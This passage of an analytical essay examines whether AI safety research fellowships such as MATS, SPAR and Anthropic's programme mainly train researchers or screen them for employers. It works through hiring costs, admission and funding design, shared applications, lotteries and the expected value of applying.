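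One person with long experience hiring for technical teams disagreed with part of Clay's argument. They said they could teach a researcher to manage people adequately but couldn't teach a manager enough about the technical work to set good priorities. If that is right, research fellowships also supply future managers. But the Constellation and Kairos staff say few research fellows move into other kinds of work.

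Fellows who start organisations can create jobs as well as fill them. Hobbhahn's Apollo Research came out of MATS, and Pivotal, another research fellowship, says a handful of its 129 alumni have started organisations. If one of the 100 fellows in the opening example founded a group that employed ten people, that group could add as much as the rest of the cohort combined. It would add less if its donors would otherwise have funded another group, or if its staff would have done similar work elsewhere. A founder who leaves a senior research job also stops supervising the juniors there.

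Kidd argues in *AI safety undervalues founders* that the field can grow quickly without lowering its quality, because funders and later-stage programmes can maintain high standards. High standards would keep weak people out, but they wouldn't provide supervisors for the good ones.

### When the host does the hiring

Anthropic reports that over 65% of its fellows have published work from the fellowship, and that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts later joined the company full time. It says it helped many more find safety work elsewhere but gives no number.

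The hiring rate is consistent with both screening and training. Anthropic may simply have hired the fellows it liked after watching them work, or the fellowship may have taught them to do the research Anthropic wants, which made them better candidates for its jobs than for most other jobs.

Anthropic could have several reasons to pay for the programme, so its funding doesn't show whether the programme mainly trains fellows or screens them. Unlike what Becker calls general training, training in skills mainly useful to Anthropic, such as familiarity with its research agenda, can pay for itself. The company can also profit from knowing better than its rivals which fellows are good. It may also think the research is worth the money even if it hires nobody.

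If fellows gain generally useful skills, those whom Anthropic doesn't hire should do better at other employers than similar people who never took part. This comparison would understate the benefit if other employers treat the lack of an Anthropic offer as a bad sign.

Anthropic could probably have filled many of these jobs from its other applicants, so its hiring rate is also weak evidence that the fellowship added researchers to the field. Even if someone equally good would have filled a fellow's job, the research she published beforehand is still a benefit, though Anthropic's staff might have done some of it without her.

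### What employers save on searching

Even if every fellow hired took a job that an equally good candidate would otherwise have filled, a fellowship could still help employers by making good people cheaper to find. A commenter raised this with Thomas-Walters, who agreed that it is a real service and should count.

Hiring from fellowships could save an employer a lot of staff time. Suppose an employer receives 600 applications and spends three minutes on each, an hour on each of 40 work tests, and four hours of staff time interviewing each of ten finalists, for a total of 110 hours. If it instead considered ten fellowship alumni, spent an hour on each one's reference and papers, and interviewed five, it would need 30 hours. The 80 hours saved would be enough to supervise a typical junior in the earlier example for 20 weeks. But if the employer put alumni through its usual process anyway, it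 would save very little.

Applicants do much of the work this service requires. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), one person reports spending 22 hours on an application to MATS, 13 of them on forms for individual streams, without getting an offer. If the 804 people who reached stream review in summer 2026 spent that long on average, they spent about 17,700 hours in total, or 140 for each offer. That is more than the employer in the example saves on one hire. However, several employers can use the same information about a fellow, and applicants can reuse their work. The same person recommends polishing the general MATS application because most other fellowships ask similar questions.

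Screening can also fill posts that would have stayed empty. *A Complete Overview of Our AI Safety Talent Pipelines* uses the term "employment marketplace failure" for skilled people who want to work in the field but can't find a suitable role. If a fellowship identifies the right person for a post and the employer would never have found her otherwise, it adds a researcher even if it teaches her nothing.

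Some employers seem to want screening on its own. They suggested to MATS Research that programmes run four-week work trials, which would produce less research but let them assess four to five times as many people.

Thomas-Walters suggested asking hiring managers what they would have spent to find the same person. To help estimate displacement, managers could also say, at the time of hiring, who else was in the final group and what they would have done if this candidate hadn't applied. Their answers would be guesses, but managers have just compared the candidates and know more about the alternatives than the fellow does. The closest thing to such evidence that Thomas-Walters found came from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which reported 15 headhunting placements where the employer hadn't otherwise been considering the person it hired.

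Employers could check these guesses against their own records by comparing alumni with other hires on staff hours spent per hire and how long each vacancy stayed open. They could also score the finalists before making an offer. When the first choice declines and the runner-up takes the job, the employer can see how good its alternative was.

### Which junior skills employers will still want

AI tools are changing what junior researchers can contribute. In the MATS Research interviews, technical employers still strongly preferred people who could quickly carry out experiments on an existing research agenda. But employers expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years, and more people with research taste and strategic judgement. They also said senior engineers benefited much more from AI tools than juniors did, because juniors often accepted badly designed code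 that someone later had to rewrite.

Kidd was more hopeful about young people. He told Cognitive Revolution that they have a good chance of being unusually skilled with the latest tools, because nobody has had long to learn them. He said applicants now have to be very proficient with AI, and that some companies allow it in coding interviews. He expected that checking AI output would remain important, and that people who can manage others would become the most sought-after within a year or two.

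Since then, AI has become very good at part of what fellowships try to teach. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code. At least two human experts attempted each task under the same conditions, with 40 hours on one high-end AI chip. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same score as the best expert attempt with less than half the computing time, making it 2.3 times as efficient (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert.

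Jaffe and Sherburn didn't test problem selection, which fellows learn more slowly than experiment design. Fellowships may therefore be best at teaching the part of research taste that employers can now get most cheaply from a model.

The models still had weaknesses that a trained junior could make up for. The strongest human experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. The tasks also came with a clear score, while safety research often has no agreed one. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half, although four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop.

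The alternative to hiring a fellow can now be an AI model rather than another person. A senior researcher might use a model instead of a junior colleague if the job is mainly running experiments on a problem someone else has chosen. A fellow who can notice that a promising result is only noise would be harder to replace and would take up less of her supervisor's time.

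## What each view implies for design and funding

If employers increasingly want researchers who can tell a real result from noise, a fellowship can either teach people to do this or look for people who already can. These aims lead to programmes that differ in whom they admit, how long they last and who funds them.

### Whom to admit

On the training view, a fellowship should admit the people who will improve most, while on the screening view it should admit capable people whom employers can't yet recognise. Both criteria can favour someone other than the strongest applicant. Someone with three well-known safety papers may have little left to learn in twelve weeks, and employers can already see that she is capable.

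Admitting the strongest applicants produces the best placement rates. Suppose employers hire anyone who scores at least 7 out of 10 for research ability. Programme A admits people who would score 8 without it and raises them to 8.5. Programme B admits people who would score 5 and raises them to 7 on average, so about half of them are hired. Programme A's placement rate is twice as high, but its fellows would have found jobs anyway. Programme B raises its fellows' scores four times as much, and those who are hired would not have been without it.

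The same conflict arises over commitment. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of hiring needs, Weronika Żurek notes that fellows who care less about the field's mission may be less likely to stay, but that a programme has more potential to change what they do.

Kidd replies that good mentors are scarce, so they should work with whoever will produce most. This makes sense if mentoring raises everyone's output by a similar proportion. If it adds 20%, someone who would have produced ten units of research gains two, while someone who would have produced four gains 0.8. The weaker fellow would have to improve by 50% to gain as much. Beginners may well improve that much, but the study of leading accelerators found that experienced founders gained more, which supports Kidd. However, the strongest fellows' total output isn't evidence for his argument, which depends on how much mentoring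 adds, because they would have produced most of that output anyway.

Mentors could forecast how good a researcher each finalist will be a year after the fellowship, and how good she would be by then without it. These forecasts would be guesses, but making them would get mentors to think about how much the fellowship would help each finalist.

### How many to admit

On the training view, a programme should keep adding fellows until a new fellow would gain less than the others lose through reduced supervision. On the screening view, it also has to protect its reputation, because employers learn less from a fellowship that admits weaker people. This could explain why many fellowships, according to Żurek, accept fewer people than they have room for. But admission scores barely distinguish applicants near the cutoff, so a programme that leaves places empty is probably turning away people about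 as good as its weakest fellows.

The number of people who try to enter the field matters too. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone* models people who spend months trying to change careers. When ability isn't too unequal, and there are many more candidates than posts, its result is roughly

best number of candidates per post = V ÷ c

Here V is the value of the work an average candidate would do in the post, and c is the useful work and donations the world loses when an attempt fails. If V is $600,000 and c is $20,000, the field should want about 30 candidates per post. Beyond that, adding a candidate loses more value than it gains by slightly improving the eventual hire. If a few people are far better than everyone else, a much wider search is worthwhile, but nobody has measured how unequal candidates are. The model also assumes that employers always pick the best people,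 so weak admission tests would lower the figure of 30.

Kairos (2026), which runs SPAR, reports 6,000 applications for SPAR's latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier. It says the latest round drew many more weak applications but also more strong ones.

### How long to run

The training view favours longer fellowships because training takes time, especially for skills such as choosing a problem. The screening view favours ending a fellowship once another week of observation wouldn't change anyone's opinion of the fellow. Employers asked MATS Research for both longer observation and four-week trials. Four weeks may be enough to find out who works well in a particular team, but not who can work alone.

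A programme could do some training and some screening. One that takes 100 fellows for twelve weeks supervises 1,200 fellow-weeks. With the same amount of supervision, it could take 150 people for four weeks and keep the best 75 for another eight. Most of the burden would fall on the 75 who leave. One MATS fellow, who wrote *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety*, quit a job and gave up a flat in South Africa to take part. Few people could sensibly do that for a four-week trial, so the first stage would have to be remote.

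### What to measure

If a programme mainly trains people, it should give fellows similar research tasks at the start and end, and have someone grade the work without knowing which came first. If it mainly screens them for employers, it should check whether mentors' evaluations predict how fellows later perform at work, and whether its reviewers agree. A manager with technical hiring experience in industry described a selection round that failed because reviewers had different ideas of a strong candidate, and this disagreement wasn't visible in the final scores. Any programme that has two people score the same application can check for such disagreement.

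Placement rates and satisfaction scores don't show whether a fellowship trains researchers or screens them for employers. Pivotal reports that fellows rate its programme 8.8 out of 10, but warns that such scores are easy to game and don't measure research impact.

Kairos identified about 80 people who took full-time AI safety jobs after its programmes. It credits the programmes with a large fraction of these moves, partly because many of the people had dealt only with Kairos programmes. That makes it less likely that another programme was responsible, but these people might still have found jobs on their own.

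A funder who rewards programmes for placing fellows in jobs gives them a reason to admit the applicants who need the programme least. The funder would do better to compare each programme's placement rate with the rate predicted from its fellows' earlier records, much as Baek and Hegde did for accelerators.

### Who should pay

Under Becker's theory, an employer should pay to teach only skills that rivals can't use, and fellows should pay for their own training in general research skills, usually by accepting a low stipend.

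Some people can't afford to pay for their own training. In *Beyond Becker*, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke point out that, on Becker's theory, people get too little training only if they can't pay or borrow, so improving access to loans may work better than subsidies. This seems incomplete for AI safety. If a fellow's research makes AI safer, most of the benefit goes to people who will never pay her, so her future salary understates the value of her training. Donors therefore have a reason to fund it even if she could borrow.

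Employers also pay for training in general skills more often than Becker's theory predicts. Acemoglu and Pischke argue in *The Structure of Wages and Investment in General Training* that this happens because labour market frictions keep wages from rising as fast as skill. Suppose an employer funds a $50,000 fellowship that raises the value of a researcher's work by $60,000 a year, but rivals can't easily see the improvement, so her wage rises by only $35,000. The employer keeps the other $25,000 a year and recovers its money in two years.

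*The Theory of Human Capital Revisited* (2002) adds that an employer has more reason to pay for training in general skills if it can also teach skills specific to itself. This fits Anthropic's fellowship, in which fellows learn both general research skills and the company's own research agenda.

In the $50,000 example, the employer profits because rivals can't see how much the fellow has improved. If the employer published a detailed evaluation of her, rivals would bid up her wage and the employer would lose the $25,000 a year. A company that pays for training therefore has a reason to keep its assessments private, whereas a good screening programme mainly works by publishing them.

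Pallais argued that no single employer has enough reason to pay for public information about workers, so employers would have to share the cost or donors would have to cover it. A programme could charge employers a fee for each fellow they hire. In the earlier example, hiring from a fellowship saved an employer 80 hours of staff time, worth $8,000 at $100 an hour. A fee of that size would cover less than a fifth of a $50,000 fellowship, though avoiding one bad hire could be worth far more to the employer. Fees would also tempt programmes to steer fellows towards AI companies, which can pay more than charities or governments.

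Donors cover most of the cost of these fellowships. Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy have funded MATS Research's programmes, and Coefficient Giving has given Kairos $50 million for two years. On either view, AI companies that regularly hire fellows should probably pay a larger share, but programmes that depend on company money would find it harder to stay independent.

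### Shared applications and tests

*2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* describes an applicant who spent about 61 hours applying to seven programmes and got three offers. MATS and Astra accepted the same coding test and references, so the applicant didn't have to repeat a two-hour test. Applicants could save much more time if programmes shared more of the process.

Kairos is building a database called Talent Commons that could do this. It would let organisations share information about applicants and programme participants who consent, and Kairos has begun a pilot with several organisations in the United States. People can see everything on their profile, add to it or leave at any time. Kairos hopes to build a single application for several research programmes on top of the database, but this isn't part of the pilot. Kairos' *Contract Software Engineer* (2026),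 a job advertisement, lists MATS, Constellation and BlueDot among the organisations the database is for, and Kairos' *Head of Talent Operations* adds GovAI.

The software should be fairly cheap. The advertised contractor rate is $70 to $120 an hour for three to five months, or about $18,000 to $106,000 in total, depending on hours. Applicants bear the main risk, because a leak or a bad evaluation could damage their careers. One applicant, discussing an earlier proposal, was willing to share a CV for up to a year but not work-test results, since one failure could then affect every application. Leaving the database may not protect applicants either, because if those with good results stay in, employers may assume the worst about everyone else.

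A shared test also makes it harder for suitable people to recover from a wrong rejection. Suppose five programmes each use their own test, each test passes 80% of suitable people, and the tests' errors are independent. Only about one suitable person in 3,000 will be rejected by all five programmes. If the programmes instead share the result of one such test, one suitable person in five will be. A shared test should therefore only rule out people who clearly aren't ready, and applicants should be able to retake it.

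A common application may not save employers much time. A recruiter who looked into one for AI safety and effective altruism organisations found that about 20 of them would use it, mainly for operations jobs. The recruiter estimated that it would save them 500 to 1,350 hours a year if it included vetting, but would take longer than that to run. Most employers still wanted their own application process, and an easier form would attract more unsuitable applicants.

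But this estimate left out applicants' time. If 2,000 people each saved ten hours, they would save 20,000 hours in total. A common application could therefore be worthwhile for the field even if no employer would pay for it, so a donor could reasonably fund it. Programmes could test it cheaply by running it alongside their normal process for one round, then checking whether it would have led them to reject anyone they admitted.

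Employers might also respond by hiring earlier. In Vohra's model in *Unraveling and Inefficient Matching*, firms that expect rivals to poach their best workers recruit before anyone knows who the best are. They accept weaker hires in return for keeping them longer. The threat of poaching affects when firms hire more strongly if rivals can easily see how good a firm's workers are. If Talent Commons made fellows' evaluations widely visible, companies might start making offers before the fellowship had revealed much about the fellows' ability.

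### Teaching before selecting

A programme could teach a large group cheaply and then choose its fellows from among them, as Nanda does in his stream. Both views support this, because people who don't continue still learn something and mentors see candidates do research before choosing.

Using Nanda's selection process for a whole MATS cohort would be expensive. He takes about four people into his first phase for every one who continues. At that ratio, MATS would need to teach 480 people to fill 120 places. Paying each of them $3,000 would cost $1.44 million, about two-thirds of the cohort's stipends for twelve weeks. Not paying them would favour people who can afford to work for nothing. Mentors would also have to judge four times as many projects, though research managers could do much of this.

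Programmes such as SPAR already do some of this screening at low cost. Kairos expects SPAR to accept well over 500 people in the current round. MATS and other full-time programmes could let the best participants skip the first stage of admission, based on the work they have already done.

### What to offer rejected applicants

Most rejected applicants get a standard letter telling them to try again. In *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety*, the South African fellow proposes that programmes write references for the strongest rejected applicants, describing their strengths and weaknesses and explaining why they didn't get a place. Other programmes could then spend less time reviewing them. Żurek similarly suggests that near-miss applicants go straight to the second round elsewhere. GovAI's *Talent Program Manager*, another job advertisement, mentions an existing referral pipeline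 that GovAI may expand.

The time this help takes depends on how many people get it. At half an hour each, references for the 63 people on the summer 2026 MATS waitlist would have taken about 32 hours, and individual feedback for everyone who didn't get an offer would have taken more than 1,000. A quicker option is to write a few versions of the rejection letter. *AI fellowship rejection letter templates and lessons* recommends at least two, each with useful next steps, and ML4Good has seven, including one for people who are overqualified and might teach instead. MATS has also sent at least one late-stage applicant long feedback on a work test, much of it written by a language model.

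On the training view, feedback is an inexpensive way to teach applicants what to work on next, but on the screening view it can make the selection test less reliable by showing them what graders want. References for rejected applicants avoid this problem and help both applicants and employers, but they weaken the programme's reputation by suggesting that its own fellows aren't much better. No programme therefore has much reason to be the first to offer them, and the South African fellow thinks only the largest ones could.

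### Lotteries and published results

A lottery near the cutoff costs very little money, but it hurts applicants who lose a place they would otherwise have got, and mentors who have to take someone lower on their list. The loss of quality would probably be small. Suppose the correlation between finalists' scores and later performance is 0.2, and the people at the bottom of the offer list scored 0.8 standard deviations higher than those on the waitlist. They would then be expected to perform 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 standard deviations better. If a lottery replaced 32 of 126 fellows with people from the waitlist, the cohort's average performance would fall by only about 0.04 standard deviations.

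If fellowships mainly train researchers, a programme loses little by choosing among borderline applicants by lottery, and can use the results to measure how much it teaches. If they mainly screen, there is less reason to run a lottery, because choosing the right people is the programme's main job. But even then, its organisers should want to know whether the last people they admit are better than the first ones they reject.

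Publishing results for near-miss applicants takes even less work. Looking up the careers of 126 people at 20 minutes each would take 42 hours, plus time to deal with consent and privacy. The main risk is to the programme's reputation, since it may lose donations if it publishes a modest effect while others advertise 90% placement rates. Funders can prevent this by requiring every large programme they support to publish the comparison, and by paying for the work.

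### What applicants should conclude

If fellowships mainly train people, applicants should choose a programme for its mentor and project, and ask how many hours of supervision they will get. People who don't get in can still learn some of the same skills elsewhere and try again. If fellowships mainly screen people, applicants should care more about which employers trust the programme's judgement. Someone who already has strong papers and well-known references may do better to apply for jobs directly.

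Pivotal offers a way to decide whether an application is worth the effort in *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* Its calculation amounts to

expected value = p × (S − W + B) + I − h × t

Here p is the chance of getting in, S is the stipend, W is the income the applicant would give up, and B is the value of everything else the fellowship provides. A small allowance, I, set at £10, covers what people learn by applying. The application takes t hours, which the applicant values at h each. In Pivotal's example, a student has a 2% chance of getting in and, if accepted, would get a £7,500 stipend, give up £3,000 of income and value the other benefits at £8,000. Four hours at £20 each cost £80, so applying is worth 0.02 × £12,500 + £10 − £80 = £180.

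A long application can make applying not worth the time. If the same student had to spend 22 hours before getting any response, applying would be worth −£180. If only the first four hours were compulsory, and she had a 36.5% chance of reaching the stage that takes the other 18, it would be worth about +£49. That percentage is the share of all applicants who reached stream review at MATS in summer 2026. Programmes that put their long tasks late therefore save applicants a lot of wasted work. Pivotal has since shortened its main form to under an hour for most people.

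An applicant who replied to Pivotal thought the calculation was too encouraging. Many people already send as many applications as they have energy for, so time spent on a long shot leaves less for more promising applications. A few applicants may also be likely to get in while most have almost no chance. Rejections are demoralising and usually come without feedback. Pivotal answered that people who hate applying can value their time more highly, perhaps at £200 an hour. At that rate, the student shouldn't apply even to the four-hour programme.

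An applicant should also lower her estimate of p after repeated rejections. Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to be a strong applicant, with a 20% chance of getting in each time she applies, or a weak one, with a 1% chance. Her first application has a 10.5% chance of success. After five rejections, she should put only a 26% chance on being a strong applicant, and her sixth application has about a 6% chance of success. If she has learned a lot since the early rejections, they are weaker evidence of her current chances.

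Advice to applicants conflicts. *Don't think, just apply! (usually)* favours making many applications over taking small courses or doing independent projects, because each application might succeed and gives some evidence of fit. *Stop Applying And Get To Work* recommends finding problems that need fixing and offering to help for free. On either view, the first few applications are probably worthwhile, especially short ones that reuse the same answers. After several rejections without feedback, an applicant will often gain more from spending 20 hours on a small piece of public research than on another application, because she learns something and employers can see the result.
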